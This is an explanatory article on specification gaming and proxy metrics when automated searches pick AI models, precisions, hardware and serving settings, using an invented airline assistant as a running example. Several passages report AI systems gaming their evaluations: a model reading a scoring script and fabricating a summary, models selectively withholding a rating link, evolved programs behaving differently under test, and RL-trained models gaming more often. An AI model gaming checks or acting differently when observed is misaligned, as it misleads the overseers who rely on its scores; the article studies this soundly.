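# Specification gaming and proxy objectives in the automated optimisation of AI systems

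## How an AI system is optimised automatically, and where intent can be lost

In automated optimisation, a program instead of an engineer chooses some of an AI system's parts, such as the model, the numerical format of its weights, the tools it can call, the code that runs it or the chip it runs on. The program tries many combinations, scores each and keeps the one with the best score. Most scores combine accuracy, cost and latency, which is the time a user or another program waits for a result.

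The score stands in for the designer's *intent*, which is what the designer wants from the finished system in use, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *objective* is the formula, with its targets and limits, that the program has to maximise or satisfy. The program can do this without serving the intent. When a candidate meets the objective in a way that defeats the intent, researchers call it *specification gaming*.

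### The search loop

A search starts from a space of candidates, which are the designs it may consider. An optimiser, which can be anything from random sampling to a language-model agent, proposes candidates from that space. An evaluator, which includes all the code, tests, judges and measuring equipment needed for scoring, gives each candidate a score. A rule keeps the candidates that score well, and these usually guide the next proposals. When time or money runs out, the designer deploys the winner, which real users then use for the first time.

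The simplest keeping rule fits on one line. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran searches in which a language model rewrites a program round after round. Let bₖ be the best program after round k, cₖ the new proposal and S the score. Then:

bₖ = cₖ if S(cₖ) > S(bₖ₋₁), and bₖ = bₖ₋₁ otherwise.

Before each proposal, the model receives the task description, the current best program and feedback on the last attempt. The search selects candidates only by S, so a property that does not affect S has no influence on the choice, however much it would matter to a customer. A search's *selection pressure* is how strongly it favours high scores, and it grows with the number of candidates and the amount of feedback.

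Several branches of engineering use this loop. Neural architecture search looks for the layout of a network, meaning its operations and how they connect. *NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) divides this method into a search space, a search strategy and an estimate of performance, most commonly accuracy. Automated hardware design does the same for chips. Candidates differ in, for example, the number of arithmetic units or the size of the memory, and the evaluator is often a simulator.

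Configuration tuning chooses settings such as model size, batch size and numerical precision without changing the network's design. *ACSeL* (Wang, Chiang and Marculescu, 2026) puts the number of candidates at around ten million for one family of models on one generation of GPUs. That is too many to test, so its search predicts quality and speed. An existing speed predictor, used without correction, accepted many configurations that exceeded their latency limits on the real device. The optimiser can also be a language model. *From Bits to Chips* (2026) prompts one to choose a precision that fits a 10 GB memory limit, and tells it that it will receive the accuracy after each trial.

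A router selects which model answers each request. A search over routers looks for a rule that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to strong models.

Code-rewriting agents search over programs. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its language model changes good programs, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption code on Google's own chips. In that work, only top-ranked programs that are also correct go back into the pool for further changes.

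### A customer-support assistant

Suppose an airline wants an assistant that answers customers' messages, changes bookings and issues refunds. A program picks one of six models, one of three precisions (16, 8 or 4 bits per weight), one of eight sets of tools and one of four types of GPU, which gives 576 candidates. The objective is the highest accuracy, measured as the share of 200 test conversations that leave the booking database in the correct state. The 95th-percentile latency, the delay that 95 of every 100 requests stay within, must not exceed three seconds, and the cost per request must not exceed two cents.

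The airline and its numbers are invented, but real candidates differ at least as much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared 14 models from that year on 50 airline customer-service tasks, running each model in the same agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the tasks for $180, and DeepSeek V3 solved 18% for $11. DeepSeek R1 solved only 10% for $30, so price did not reliably predict performance.

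The choices also depend on each other. For example, 8-bit arithmetic runs faster than 16-bit on AMD's MI300A, but *The Price of Precision* (2026) found that on the MI355X, the 8-bit format it tested was slower than 16-bit at processing the prompt. An engineer who chooses the precision before the GPU can therefore miss the best pair, which is a good reason to let a program search over both together.

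### Three places where intent drops out

**Some goals may never be written down.** The airline wants its assistant to serve customers who write in Portuguese, but if all 200 test conversations are in English, a model that fails in Portuguese loses no points. Such omissions are hard to avoid because people often discover what they want by looking at results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how users state their goals to AlphaEvolve, compares this with ordinary science, where many details of an experiment emerge only once the work is under way.

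*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects older cases from researchers who use simulated evolution to produce programs and designs. One search for an optical system produced a design that met every formal requirement and beat previously published designs by a factor of two, but included a lens over 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to rule out such a lens because no optician would have proposed one.

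The choice of precision is a closer parallel to the airline. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights. In the worst case, a model called Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks, going from 16 to 4 bits barely changed the final score, from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of tool calls that named a tool outside the model's list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the extra failures rarely affected the score. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls widened the gap between the two versions from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task area, so low precision is not harmful in general. But a designer who cares about failed calls has to include them in the objective.

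**A proxy replaces the written wish.** A *proxy metric* is what engineers measure instead of the quantity that matters, usually because it is cheaper or faster to obtain. The airline's policy forbids cancelling certain bookings. To check thousands of conversations against it, the engineers might ask a language model to mark each transcript as pass or fail. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested such a judge on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up.

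Eleven cases are few, but the explanation is simple enough to trust. The judge reads the conversation, which can end politely even when the database has been left wrong. A stronger judge still passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that had gone correctly. A rule that compared only whether a change was due with whether one took place also caught all 11, but it relies on an answer key, which a live service doesn't have.

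Energy per model call is also an unreliable proxy for energy per completed task. In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026) replayed identical model calls at two precisions and found that the 4-bit version used 10–25% less energy than the 8-bit one. In live runs with four agents and enough memory for all of them, the 4-bit version used 49% more energy for each task that passed verification, because its agents did extra work and finished fewer tasks. On a GPU with less memory, where the agents' requests competed for space, the 4-bit version of one of the two models used less energy per finished task.

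**The candidate can influence the measurement.** The airline might score its assistant by customer ratings and have the assistant itself send the rating link. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a model was instructed to share the link at the end of every conversation and was given one friendly simulated customer and one hostile one. A model that leaves the link out more often for the hostile customer improves its average rating without improving the service. The evaluator can calculate the average correctly and still get a distorted score, because the model has affected which customers are asked for a rating.

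### What counts as specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The article ends with three problems similar to those above: capturing the task in a reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the setting, and keeping the system from tampering with its own reward.

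Krakovna had been collecting examples under this name since 2018, but the idea is older. The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues gathered date back to the 1990s. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) called it "reward gaming" and built small test worlds in which a performance function, hidden from the agent, recorded whether it did what the designers intended. "Reward hacking" is another name for gaming when the score serves as a reward, though some writers keep that phrase for exploits during training, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note. Goodhart's law underlies all of these. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

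A winning candidate may perform poorly on new cases for reasons other than gaming. One is *overfitting*, which means doing better on the measured cases than on new ones because the search fitted the candidate to details of the measured cases. If the airline's 200 conversations all date from a week of snowstorms, the search will favour tools that are good at mass rebooking. The winner will have handled those conversations well without gaming, but it will be mediocre in June. A *held-out test*, a set of cases that the search never sees, can reveal this if it comes from a different week.

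Measurement noise changes scores by chance. Jang and colleagues repeated a run of 456 conversations without changing anything, and the average score moved by about 1.5 points. A single repeat gives only a rough estimate, but noise of that size makes a one-point lead between two of the airline's candidates meaningless.

A bug in the evaluator exists before any search begins. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found one in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring code counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues wrote the do-nothing agent to expose the bug, but it would have been an example of gaming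 if a search had kept it for its score.

Lastly, a genuine gain may not show up in the overall result because something else limits performance. Suppose the search finds a precision that halves the model's computing time, but the new requests spend nearly all their time waiting for the airline's booking database. The customer would notice no difference. Gallego calls such cases benign. In an audit of GPU programs in the same paper, 53 programs beat their starting point on the measured cases, but for 16 of them the gain did not carry over to a held-out case. Gallego attributed 11 of these failures to gaming, three to overfitting and two to this benign cause. The searches ran on a single chip, once for each pairing of task and model, so these proportions could easily change.

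Gaming and overfitting can overlap. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small neural networks had to learn which items were food and which were poison. The researchers had presented the two in strict alternation, and the best networks alternated between eating and not eating, whatever the item. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. The networks' behaviour was both overfitting to an accident in the data and gaming of the score.

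### Why gaming needs no intention to cheat

An optimisation loop can produce specification gaming without anyone intending it. Suppose that 90 of the airline's 200 test conversations contain requests that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. One of the eight tool sets happens to include no booking tools. An assistant with that set cannot change anything, so it passes all 90 conversations, or 45% of the test, quickly and at low cost. If every other candidate within the latency and cost limits scores below 45%, the search returns an assistant that cannot change a booking, and no step in the process compares that assistant with what the airline wanted.

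Simulated evolution can produce results that look cunning. Charles Ofria worked with short self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. This required no awareness of the experimenter, because mutation produced variants at random and the test deleted the fast copiers that did not stall.

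Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the real goal, so a search is more likely to find the loophole first. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They also warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, whatever the model's motive. Language models can describe what they are doing, so it is reasonable to ask what they know when they game a test. In another of the group's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. The model read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answer, and then made up a summary. Training seems to affect how often models do this kind of thing. In four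 pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its tests 32% to 170% more often than the version before it. But programs that exploited the test also scored highest in Gallego's searches, where none of the three language models had instructions to game anything.

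## Measuring speed and cost by proxy

The airline's search has to check every candidate against two limits, three seconds and two cents per request, and measuring either accurately takes time. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* that measuring one small image network on its target device takes about 20 seconds, because single runs vary too much to be reliable. A typical search tries 10,000 networks or more, so measuring them all on one device would take over 50 hours. At the same rate, measuring the ten million configurations that ACSeL chooses from would take more than six years.

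Searches therefore estimate latency from something easier to measure. The estimate does not have to be exact. One that is 30% too low for every candidate still identifies the fastest, although some candidates that take more than three seconds in practice will pass a three-second limit. Errors that vary between candidates do more harm because they change the ranking.

### Parameters and FLOPs

The easiest proxy to measure is the parameter count, the number of weights in the model. An engineer can calculate it from the design alone. It doesn't reflect what the weights are used for, how many layers must run in sequence, or which device runs the model.

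*Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong et al., 2025) trained small language models with 6 to 30 blocks of layers. For a given number of parameters, deep and narrow models were generally the most accurate. But a GPU has to finish one layer before it can start the next, so deeper models are slower. When the models had three seconds to generate 1,000 tokens, those with 12 blocks did best. The paper also scaled seven designs until their latencies were within 3% of each other, which gave sizes from 601 to 889 million parameters. The most accurate had 837 million, so a search that used parameter count as a proxy for latency would have rated it almost 40% slower than the smallest.

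Parameter count is still a reasonable proxy for memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search over model designs at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The search converts a memory budget into a target parameter count and penalises designs that miss it. The conversion allows for the precision of the weights and the memory the model needs while running.

FLOPs are the number of floating-point operations a model performs. For a language model, the count is roughly two per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The count doesn't account for the time spent moving data or whether the device can do several operations at once.

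FLOPs can be a poor proxy for latency. *HW-NAS-Bench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two across a standard collection of small image networks. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of networks in the same order and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The correlation was 0.74 on a Raspberry Pi, 0.36 on a small NVIDIA GPU and 0.18 on Google's Edge TPU, a chip built for neural networks. Ignoring ties, 0.18 means that the network with fewer FLOPs was faster in only about 59% of pairs.

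### One token from an 8-billion-parameter model

The weakness of FLOPs as a proxy for speed is easy to calculate for language models. When Llama-3.1-8B, with 16-bit weights, generates one token for one user on an NVIDIA H100, its roughly 8 billion parameters require about 16 billion operations. The H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic would take about 0.016 milliseconds.

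The GPU also has to read every weight from its memory. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the shortest possible time for this as

t = (W + K) / B,

where W is the size of the weights, K is the size of the KV cache (the stored results for earlier tokens, which the model reads again at each step) and B is the memory bandwidth. For this model W is 16.06 GB. With 2,048 tokens of context, K is 0.27 GB. The H100's bandwidth is 3,350 GB per second.

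| | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 16 billion | 16 billion |
| Arithmetic time | 0.016 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Weights and KV cache to read | 16.33 GB | 8.30 GB |
| Memory time | 4.87 ms | 2.48 ms |

The GPU can calculate while it reads, so the slower of the two determines the minimum latency. Here, reading takes 300 times as long as arithmetic. Storing the weights in 8 bits nearly halves the minimum latency without changing the number of operations, so a search that used FLOPs would score the two versions the same.

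But the memory time is only a lower limit, and real systems can be much slower. Chen found that the H100 ran this model at only 30% of the speed that the formula allows, or about 16 ms per token. Part of the reason is that the CPU has to launch each kernel, a small program that runs one computation on the GPU, and a fast GPU often finishes one kernel before the next is ready. On a similar model, replaying a recorded sequence of launches cut the time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 ms. The same change gained only 3% on the L4, a cheaper GPU with about an eleventh of the bandwidth, because reading memory takes up most of the time there.

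The speedup from using fewer bits per weight also depends on the software. On the L4, Chen timed a 7-billion-parameter model at 62 ms per token in 16-bit form. Three 4-bit versions, each run with different software, took 59, 45 and 17 ms. The slowest 4-bit version converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which cancels nearly all of the time saved. Bits per weight is therefore another proxy that can mislead a search, though it is better than FLOPs for this workload.

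Reading the weights from memory limits speed less when a server handles many users at once, because it reads them once and uses them for everyone's next token. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 between 25 and 49 simultaneous requests. Arithmetic is also the main limit when processing a long prompt, because the model handles all the prompt's tokens together, so FLOPs are a much better guide there.

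Long contexts have the opposite effect, since every user has a separate KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of an older model, Llama-2-13B, at 0.82 MB per token. Eight users with 4,000 tokens each would add about 26 GB of reading per step, as much as the model's weights.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide some of their layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, points out that their FLOPs depend on the number of experts each token uses, but their memory traffic depends on the number of different experts used across the whole batch. If a model has 256 experts and each token uses eight, a single token uses 3% of them, while a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% if the choices are evenly spread. Neither the total nor the active parameter count predicts latency at both batch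 sizes.

### Lookup tables, learned predictors and simulators

Engineers build a lookup table by timing each type of layer once on the target device. They then estimate a new model's latency by adding up the times of its layers. The sum leaves out interactions between layers. Some devices run several operations in parallel, and compilers often merge neighbouring operations into one.

How much this matters depends on the device. Li and colleagues compared such sums with measurements for 100 random networks. The rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.92 on three of the devices, but on the Edge TPU it was only 0.36 for one set of networks and 0.58 for another. They suspected that the Edge TPU's compiler caused the weaker correlation.

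Dudziak, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *BRP-NAS*, found that adding up the latencies of individual layers came within 10% of the true latency for only 33% of networks on a desktop GPU. They then worked out how this error affected a search that was given every network's accuracy and had to estimate only latency. At some latency limits, the search chose a network up to 8 percentage points less accurate than the best one available.

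Researchers still use lookup tables, as Fu and colleagues did in their 2025 search for language models. Their models stack blocks that run strictly in sequence, so summing the table's entries probably misses less than it does for image networks with parallel branches.

Dudziak and colleagues replaced the sum with a learned predictor, a neural network that takes the candidate's whole layout as a graph and outputs a latency. After training on 900 measured networks, its predictions were within 10% of the measured latency for 97% of networks on the same GPU. But a predictor trained on one device can fail on another, and collecting measurements for each new device can take days.

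Later work tried to reuse them across devices. Lu and colleagues proved that if two devices rank all networks by speed in the same order, they have the same set of best trade-offs between accuracy and latency. Any latency limit on one device then admits the same networks as some limit on the other, so the most accurate network within the limit is also the same. The condition nearly holds between similar phones but not between a phone and an Edge TPU. In a case where it fails, Li and colleagues found that a network chosen for speed on a programmable chip took 20.7 ms on the small NVIDIA GPU, while one chosen for that GPU took 10.0 ms with similar accuracy.

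Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2024), in *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search*, trained a predictor on a pool of devices and then adapted it to a new device with about 20 measurements. They stress that the result depends heavily on which networks the engineer measures. If these are too alike, the predictor learns little about other networks. ACSeL's uncorrected predictor accepted configurations that exceeded their latency limits, which shows that the problem also occurs with language models.

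Simulators model the hardware and serving software step by step. They are the only option for a chip that does not exist yet, and they can include effects that a single latency figure leaves out, such as request queues. Liu lists several current tools, including Vidur and KernelSight-LM, which predict a server's performance from the timings of individual operations, and AIConfigurator, which searches a database of measured kernels in seconds. Liu's own method is simpler. It uses formulas like the memory calculation above to rule out bad configurations before anyone simulates or runs them.

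A simulator's accuracy depends on its constants and the load it assumes. When Liu measured the network between two servers, data moved at 43 GB per second, not the nominal 100. The assumed load can reverse a ranking, as Liu found when comparing two ways of spreading a 671-billion-parameter model over 16 GPUs. For a single user, splitting every layer across all the GPUs gave a minimum of 4.9 ms per token, against 11.8 ms for giving each GPU its own experts and its own users. But with 8,000 tokens of context per user, the first layout fits only about 70 users, while the second fits about 644. Liu calculated these limits and has yet to check them against a full set of measurements, but the difference in capacity is large enough to decide the choice for a busy service.

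### Timing the target device

Running the candidate on the real device captures everything the other methods leave out, at least for the workload the engineer runs. The search that produced Nemotron Nano 2, an earlier NVIDIA model, used this method. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how the team worked out a memory budget of 19.66 GiB for one type of GPU, then measured throughput on that GPU with the serving software vLLM. The team used inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 16,000, which it considered typical of reasoning tasks. A different design could be faster for short questions with short answers.

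Current practice thus uses parameter counts and formulas to remove candidates that cannot fit, tables or predictors to guide the search, and real timings to choose among the few that remain.

Timings also vary between sessions. Chen ran the same model in three separate cloud sessions on an H100 and got 14.9, 27.3 and 16.0 ms per token. Early drafts of the paper put the speedup from recorded kernel launches at 1.72 times, based on one session in which the unmodified version happened to be slow. Ten new sessions gave 1.26 times. The measuring tool can also distort the timings. In one of Chen's tests, a profiler, which records how long each operation takes, tripled the time per token. A candidate that is itself a program may be able to tamper with the timer.

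### What users wait for

A customer of the airline does not experience milliseconds per token on an idle GPU. The request may wait in a queue, the model has to process the prompt, and the reply then arrives piece by piece while the server handles other customers. Engineers describe this with four terms:

- *Time to first token* is the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the reply. It includes the queue and the processing of the prompt.
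- *Time between tokens* is the gap between one token and the next.
- A *service-level objective* is a target for such delays, for example that 99% of requests get their first token within one second and have no gap longer than 100 ms.
- *Goodput* is the number of requests per second that the server completes within the service-level objective.

Which delay matters depends on the use. A customer reading a long explanation wants the first words quickly and the rest at a steady pace. When the assistant is writing a command to the booking system, nobody reads the tokens as they appear, so only the time to the last token matters. The airline's three-second limit is ambiguous until someone specifies which delay it covers.

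Averages can hide long waits. Suppose a server produces a 1,000-token reply at one token every 20 ms, but stops for ten seconds in the middle. The average time per token rises only from 20 to 30 ms, which looks like a slightly slower model. Normalised latency, another common measure, divides the total time, including the queue, by the number of tokens in the reply. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests that both wait ten seconds in the queue and then receive a token every 20 ms. The request with 10 tokens has a normalised latency of 1.02 seconds and the one with 1,000 tokens has 0.03 seconds, though both users waited equally long for the first token.

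The effect also appears in real measurements. *Etalon* (Agrawal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compared two serving programs, vLLM and Sarathi-Serve, on summarising scientific papers. About 60% of requests queued for more than 25 seconds with vLLM, while none queued for more than 15 seconds with Sarathi-Serve. Yet the two programs' normalised latencies differed by only a few hundred milliseconds.

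The choice of statistic can also change which option a search picks. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so tokens arrive in bursts. In a test that Agrawal and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, speculative decoding lowered the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. A search would therefore switch it on to minimise the median but off to minimise the 99th percentile.

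### How a server can score better and serve worse

A server can improve the time between tokens by delaying some of them. Suppose the limit on this time is 100 ms. The server produces five tokens quickly, then pauses to process another user's prompt, and has the sixth token ready 450 ms after the first. The rows below show when the user gets each token, in milliseconds after the first.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
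|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent as soon as it is ready | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 450 |
| Held back | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

If the server sends tokens immediately, the last gap is 370 ms and the request fails. If it holds them back, every gap is exactly 100 ms and the request passes, although every token after the first reaches the user later. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, tried this on vLLM. The longest gaps shrank to nearly the average, throughput stayed the same, and users spent no less time waiting for something to read. The metric is at fault because it makes each token due a fixed time after the previous one, so sending a token early also brings forward the deadline for the next.

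An app can smooth how it displays text because a steady stream may be pleasant to read. This becomes a problem when a search compares two servers and counts the smoothing as speed.

Dropping late requests can improve goodput. A request that has missed its deadline adds nothing to goodput even if the server finishes it, so computing time is better spent on requests that can still count. A scheduler that maximises goodput will therefore cancel the late request, and a customer who would have received an answer half a second late gets none.

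A load test can make an overloaded system look fast without any change to the server. In a closed-loop test, each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next request. Suppose the airline's server can answer five requests per second, and the test has ten simulated users. Each user waits two seconds for a reply, safely within the limit, for as long as the test runs. Real customers send requests without waiting for the server to answer other customers. If eight requests arrive every second, the queue grows by three per second. After one minute it holds 180 requests, and the next customer waits 36 seconds.

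Liu therefore recommends open-loop tests, which send requests at a set rate however slow the server becomes. Tests also have to run long enough for the server's memory to fill, because results from the first few minutes look better than those from normal operation.

### Replacement metrics

Both of the main proposals tie deadlines to the reader. In the version by Wang and colleagues, token i is due at dᵢ = V × i, where V is the time the user needs to read one token. If tᵢ is when it arrives, the user's total waiting time is the largest value of tᵢ − dᵢ over the reply. The request is then worth

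benefit = n − α · f(waiting time),

where n is the number of tokens in the reply, f turns the wait into a penalty, and α sets how much waiting matters. Adding up the benefits and dividing by the length of the test gives *smooth goodput*. A slightly late request keeps most of its value, so the server has a reason to finish it.

This formula also has loopholes. If α is large and the reply is short, the penalty can exceed n, which makes the benefit negative. Dropping the request then scores better than answering it again, unless the designer also penalises dropped requests. The formula also credits every token, so a search that can choose the model would score higher by choosing a wordier one.

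*Etalon* instead proposes the *fluidity-index*, the share of token deadlines that the server meets. Time saved on early tokens carries over as slack for later ones. In the example above, the unsmoothed stream has built up 320 ms of slack by the fifth token, so the 370 ms gap causes no miss and holding tokens back would not improve the score. With a 100 ms target and no slack, a ten-second pause counts as 100 missed deadlines. After a miss, the deadlines restart from the late token. The first token's deadline depends on prompt length, because longer prompts take longer to process. Agrawal and colleagues report the highest token rate at which, for instance, 99% of requests score at least 0.9.

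Neither metric has replaced goodput. Liu's 2026 guide still recommends maximising it, subject to limits on the 99th percentiles of time to first token and average time per token. A search with that objective also needs open-loop traffic and a rule that counts cancelled requests as failures.

### Price per token and cost per task

The easiest cost figure to find for a model behind an API is the price per token. The airline cares about the cost per completed task, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The two can differ greatly because models need different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates.

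*OckBench* (2025) measures this on reasoning problems. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of them. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer, and the large one 39,000. The small model would have to be 14 times cheaper per token to match the large model's cost per correct answer.

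Some of these tokens are invisible to the user. *Switchcraft* (2026), which selects models for tool-calling tasks, found that GPT-5-nano averaged 272 output tokens per query, 206 of them hidden reasoning. Models also split text into tokens differently, so even the price of reading a prompt is hard to compare. The same prompts came to twice as many input tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for the GPT models. A router that ranks models by list price ignores both differences. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a comparison of 336 pairings of models and tasks in which the real cost reversed the order of the list prices about a third of the time.

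List prices still matter a lot when they are far apart. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a test on 50 cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus. List prices rank two models correctly by cost if the prices differ by a larger factor than the tokens per completed task, as they did on that test. This often won't be the case for two models with similar prices.

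Token counts are not a safe substitute for money either, because tokens have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's spending at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and bills at a reduced rate, made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. A search that minimised total tokens would therefore mostly cut cached input, the cheapest kind.

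Cutting tokens can increase cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

The same model can also cost different amounts depending on its settings. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran one small model with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average number of tokens from 1,943 to 8,728. A cost figure therefore means little unless it states the reasoning setting, and a buyer who doesn't choose one gets the provider's default. With agents, costs also differ between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran eight models four times on each coding problem and found that costs varied most on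 the most expensive problems. A search that tries each candidate only once may therefore pick one that happened to have a cheap run.

An airline that rents its own GPUs pays by the hour, so its cost per token depends on how busy they are. Chen gives rental prices of $3.50 per hour for an H100 and $0.30 for an L4. With one user at a time, the 7-billion-parameter model costs about $11.50 per million tokens on the H100 in 16-bit form and $1.45 on the L4 in 4-bit form. With four users at once, the cost on the H100 drops to about $3.60, because each step takes only a quarter longer and produces four times as many tokens. A cost per token measured when few customers are using the system would therefore be too high for busy periods.

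Even an accurate cost per completed task leaves out what failures cost. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $6.67 per completed airline task and DeepSeek V3 cost $1.22, but DeepSeek V3 left 41 of the 50 customers without a solution, while Claude Opus 4.1 left 23. If a member of staff has to help each of these customers, at a cost of more than about $9.40 per customer, Claude Opus 4.1 is cheaper overall.

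## Measuring accuracy by proxy

Measuring a candidate's speed takes seconds, but measuring the quality of its answers can take weeks. Engineers have to train a new network design before they can test its answers. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that early architecture searches trained every candidate and could take tens of thousands of GPU hours. The airline's assistant uses existing models, but nobody will know how well it works for customers until they use it.

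Searches rank candidates by proxies that are available sooner than the results they replace. Some proxies estimate the accuracy a design would reach after full training. Others, such as benchmark scores, stand in for the quality of a finished model in use.

### Short training runs and smaller versions

One shortcut is to stop training early and rank the candidates by their accuracy at that point. *FairNAS* (2019) cites a method of this kind whose ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.474 with the final ranking, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

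Early accuracy favours designs that learn quickly. In *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied about 423,000 small image networks whose accuracy was recorded after 4, 12, 36 and 108 passes through the training data. Networks with few residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers) ranked poorly at first but improved a lot with long training. A search that ranks networks by their accuracy after four passes would tend to discard them.

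Another shortcut is to train a smaller version of each candidate, or to train on less data, and assume that the ranking carries over. Less data can favour designs that need few examples, and a smaller model can mislead when the effect of a choice depends on size. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested the same compressed formats on two models from one family, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. One 4-bit format lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.36 percentage points and the larger model's by 0.02 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. An engineer who tested the format only on the smaller model might therefore have rejected it for the larger one.

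### Weight sharing

With weight sharing, engineers train one large network that contains every candidate. At each step they pick a candidate at random and update only the weights it uses. Afterwards they can score any candidate using its weights from the large network, without training it separately.

The borrowed weights are a compromise between thousands of designs, so the ranking is imperfect. The survey *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives Kendall correlations for three standard collections of image networks. The first row below is for a weight-sharing method, and the other two are for scores that need no training.

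| | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing (OSNAS) | 0.446 | 0.744 | 0.548 |
| jacob_cov | 0.066 | 0.608 | 0.230 |
| grasp | −0.266 | 0.348 | 0.365 |

A proxy can correlate fairly well with accuracy and still misrank the best candidates, which are the ones a search is meant to find. On NAS-Bench-301, Ning and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.512 for their best weight-sharing estimate, but only 31% of the networks it placed in the top 5% belonged there.

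They also found systematic errors. Weight sharing underrates large networks early in training because they learn more slowly. It also underrates skip connections. They compared 2,336 pairs of networks that were identical except that one had a skip connection where the other had a convolution, a more complex operation. The network with the convolution had higher accuracy with shared weights in 94.9% of pairs, but higher benchmark accuracy in only 39.0%. A search that changes one operation at a time would keep replacing skip connections with convolutions, although this usually lowers benchmark accuracy.

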